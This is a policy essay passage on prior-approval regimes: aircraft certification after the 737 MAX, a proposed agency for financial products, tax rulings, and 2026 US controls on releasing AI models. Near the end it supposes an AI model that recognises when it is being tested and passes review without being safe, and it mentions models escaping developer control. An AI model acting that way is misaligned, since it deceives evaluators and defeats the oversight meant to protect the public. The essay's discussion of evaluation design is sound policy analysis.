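Aircraft makers can also build on earlier approvals. In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first 737 MAX by amending the certificate of the 737, a design from the 1960s. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights within five months, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

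Boeing had a financial incentive to present the 737 MAX as similar to earlier 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show Boeing staff planning to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because a new function might require more certification work and training.

The House Transportation Committee's announcement of its final report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that Boeing's own employees carried out some of the certification tasks.

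In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so the company did more than exploit a loophole. But a firm could get some of the same benefit without lying. Its AI could write hundreds of accurate descriptions of a new system, and the firm could submit the one that made the system sound most like the old aircraft's. The FAA would do better to ask what the system can do to the aircraft if it fails, because the answer doesn't depend on how the firm describes the system.

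### An approval agency for finance

*An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, 2013) proposes extending prior approval to finance by forbidding firms to sell a new financial product until an agency has approved it under a test of social utility. Posner and Weyl attribute the 2008 financial crisis partly to speculation in complex derivatives.

The agency would mainly ask whether people would use a product to protect themselves against risk or to speculate. The Center for Economic Research and Forecasting illustrates this with life insurance. The agency would approve a policy that a breadwinner buys on his or her own life, but not one that someone buys on a third party's life. Products already on the market would stay legal without a review.

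This test is a standard, and hard to apply because the same product can serve both purposes. A contract that fixes the future price of fuel protects an airline but is a bet for a hedge fund. Firms could also rebuild a forbidden product from approved parts. Suppose the agency refuses a contract to buy wheat in a year's time at 100, but has approved two options for farmers and bakers, one to buy wheat at 100 and one to sell it at 100. A speculator could buy the first option and sell the second. Apart from the prices of the options, the speculator would gain 20 if wheat rose to 120 and lose 20 if it fell to 80, the same as under the forbidden contract. The agency would have to review combinations as well as products, and an AI could search the combinations much faster than officials.

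Critics doubt that officials would recognise the dangerous products. Cochrane (2012), in *FDA for Financial Innovation*, accepts that some products need regulation or even a ban, but argues that Posner and Weyl overlook the most dangerous ones. The Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* argues that such an agency would not have stopped the financial crisis, because few people in 1998 understood the risk building up in subprime debt. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Potential Problems with an FDA Model for Regulating Financial Products* notes that Massachusetts regulators banned sales of Apple's first public shares because they thought the price was too high.

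Approval can also protect established firms from competition. If an application costs 10 million and the profit on a product is 1 per cent of sales, a firm needs 1 billion in sales to recover the cost. AI could make the paperwork much cheaper, but a two-year review would still hurt a start-up with one product more than a bank that can sell its existing products in the meantime. Exempting existing products from approval adds to the advantage of established firms and leaves any dangerous products they already sell on the market.

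### Advance tax rulings

Tax authorities offer a voluntary form of prior approval. In the United States, a taxpayer can describe a planned transaction and ask the IRS for a private letter ruling on how it will be taxed. The ruling generally binds the IRS towards that taxpayer if the description was complete and accurate. An honest firm can therefore be certain of the tax treatment before it commits its money.

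Rulings do little to stop avoidance because they are optional. A firm can request them for its safe transactions and go ahead with the rest without asking. The IRS normally refuses to rule on whether a transaction meets the economic-substance test, so planners can't use rulings to find the test's limits.

Officials can also be too generous. The European Commission found that two Irish tax rulings had let Apple attribute most of its European profits to head offices that existed only on paper. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld the order that Ireland recover €13 billion. A multinational could use AI to prepare a request for each of many countries, then move its profits to the country that offers the most favourable ruling. EU countries now exchange information about cross-border rulings, which makes secret favours harder to give.

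### Approval of AI models in the United States

The US government has begun to control the release of AI models without a licensing statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share their most capable models with the government before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that three agencies had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a model to fall under the framework. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

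On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. His later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), notes that the framework was still unpublished in October and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Conner's description fits what OpenAI did, but two cases within a month are a small basis for describing a whole system.

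Keeping the threshold secret prevents developers from training a model to score just below it. But developers that want to comply can't see the threshold either, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asks the administration what process and standards it uses to restrict a model. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework.

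A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow the release of AI models by default. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would have to consider the harm done by blocking the model, but that the bill doesn't mention the harm of failing to block it.

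Under the draft, a developer with capable AI would only have to keep the government from proving its case, and could contest every prediction about a model nobody had used yet. It could also choose and pay its evaluators, who would not need a licence. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits. The draft's supporters could reply that a court hearing protects developers from officials who want to punish them, a real concern for a company that was in litigation with the government. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording that overrides state laws.

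Congress has since received two stronger proposals but has passed neither. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies use them internally. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

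Any such law has to define which models need approval. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the original version of a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, which relied on outside evaluators and emergency orders. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later "substantial modification". A developer couldn't avoid coverage by splitting one large training run into an original and a big update, but it could try to pass off updates as insubstantial. The bill also let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If training became more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and officials would have to wait for Congress to act.

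Developers might also manipulate the evidence. A model that recognises when it is being tested could pass a review without being safe in use, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests. Evaluators who can inspect a model's training and monitor its behaviour after release would be harder to mislead than those who see only test results.

### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

An authority can refuse a harmless product or approve a harmful one. Suppose 90 per cent of products are harmless, and each of these is worth 100 to the public, or 80 if a review delays it. The authority approves 90 per cent of the harmless products and 10 per cent of the harmful ones. If applicants learn to game the review, the authority approves half of the harmful ones. The table shows the average gain or loss to the public per product.

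| | A harmful product costs 500 | A harmful product costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | +40 | −410 |
| Approval, without gaming | +60 | +15 |
| Approval, with gaming | +40 | −185 |
| Ban on all new products | 0 | 0 |

When the harm is moderate, gaming eliminates the benefit of the review, so the law might as well allow the products and rely on liability. When the harm is severe, a review that applicants game is still much better than none, but a ban is better than either until the authority can improve its tests.

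Officials may not strike this balance well. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that officials consider the consequences for themselves, and that the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than people who died waiting for a good one. In the late 1980s AIDS patients protested against the FDA's slow reviews. In 1992 the agency began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, if the companies promised to complete further trials. Some companies then took years to complete those trials because they were already selling the drugs.

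Wrong refusals are worse than wrong approvals when patients have no other treatment, or when the authority can quickly detect and reverse a wrong approval. Tax is usually closer to the second case, because the state can often recover money it lost through a bad ruling, whereas making every business wait for permission before each transaction would be very expensive. Wrong approvals are worse when the harm they cause is large, spreads before anyone notices, and can't be undone.

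The case for prior approval of an AI model is stronger when the model can't be recalled. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within a day, as Anthropic did in June, although a day may be too long if the model can help with a major cyberattack. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that US limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. If those competitors released equally dangerous models that anyone could download, an American refusal to approve a model would prevent much less harm.

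A limited release, like the one for GPT-5.6, reduces both the harm from delay and the harm from mistaken approval, because some users get the benefits while the authority looks for problems. It works best at finding faults that appear in ordinary use. A developer could still choose partners who are unlikely to find any, so the authority should have a say in choosing them.
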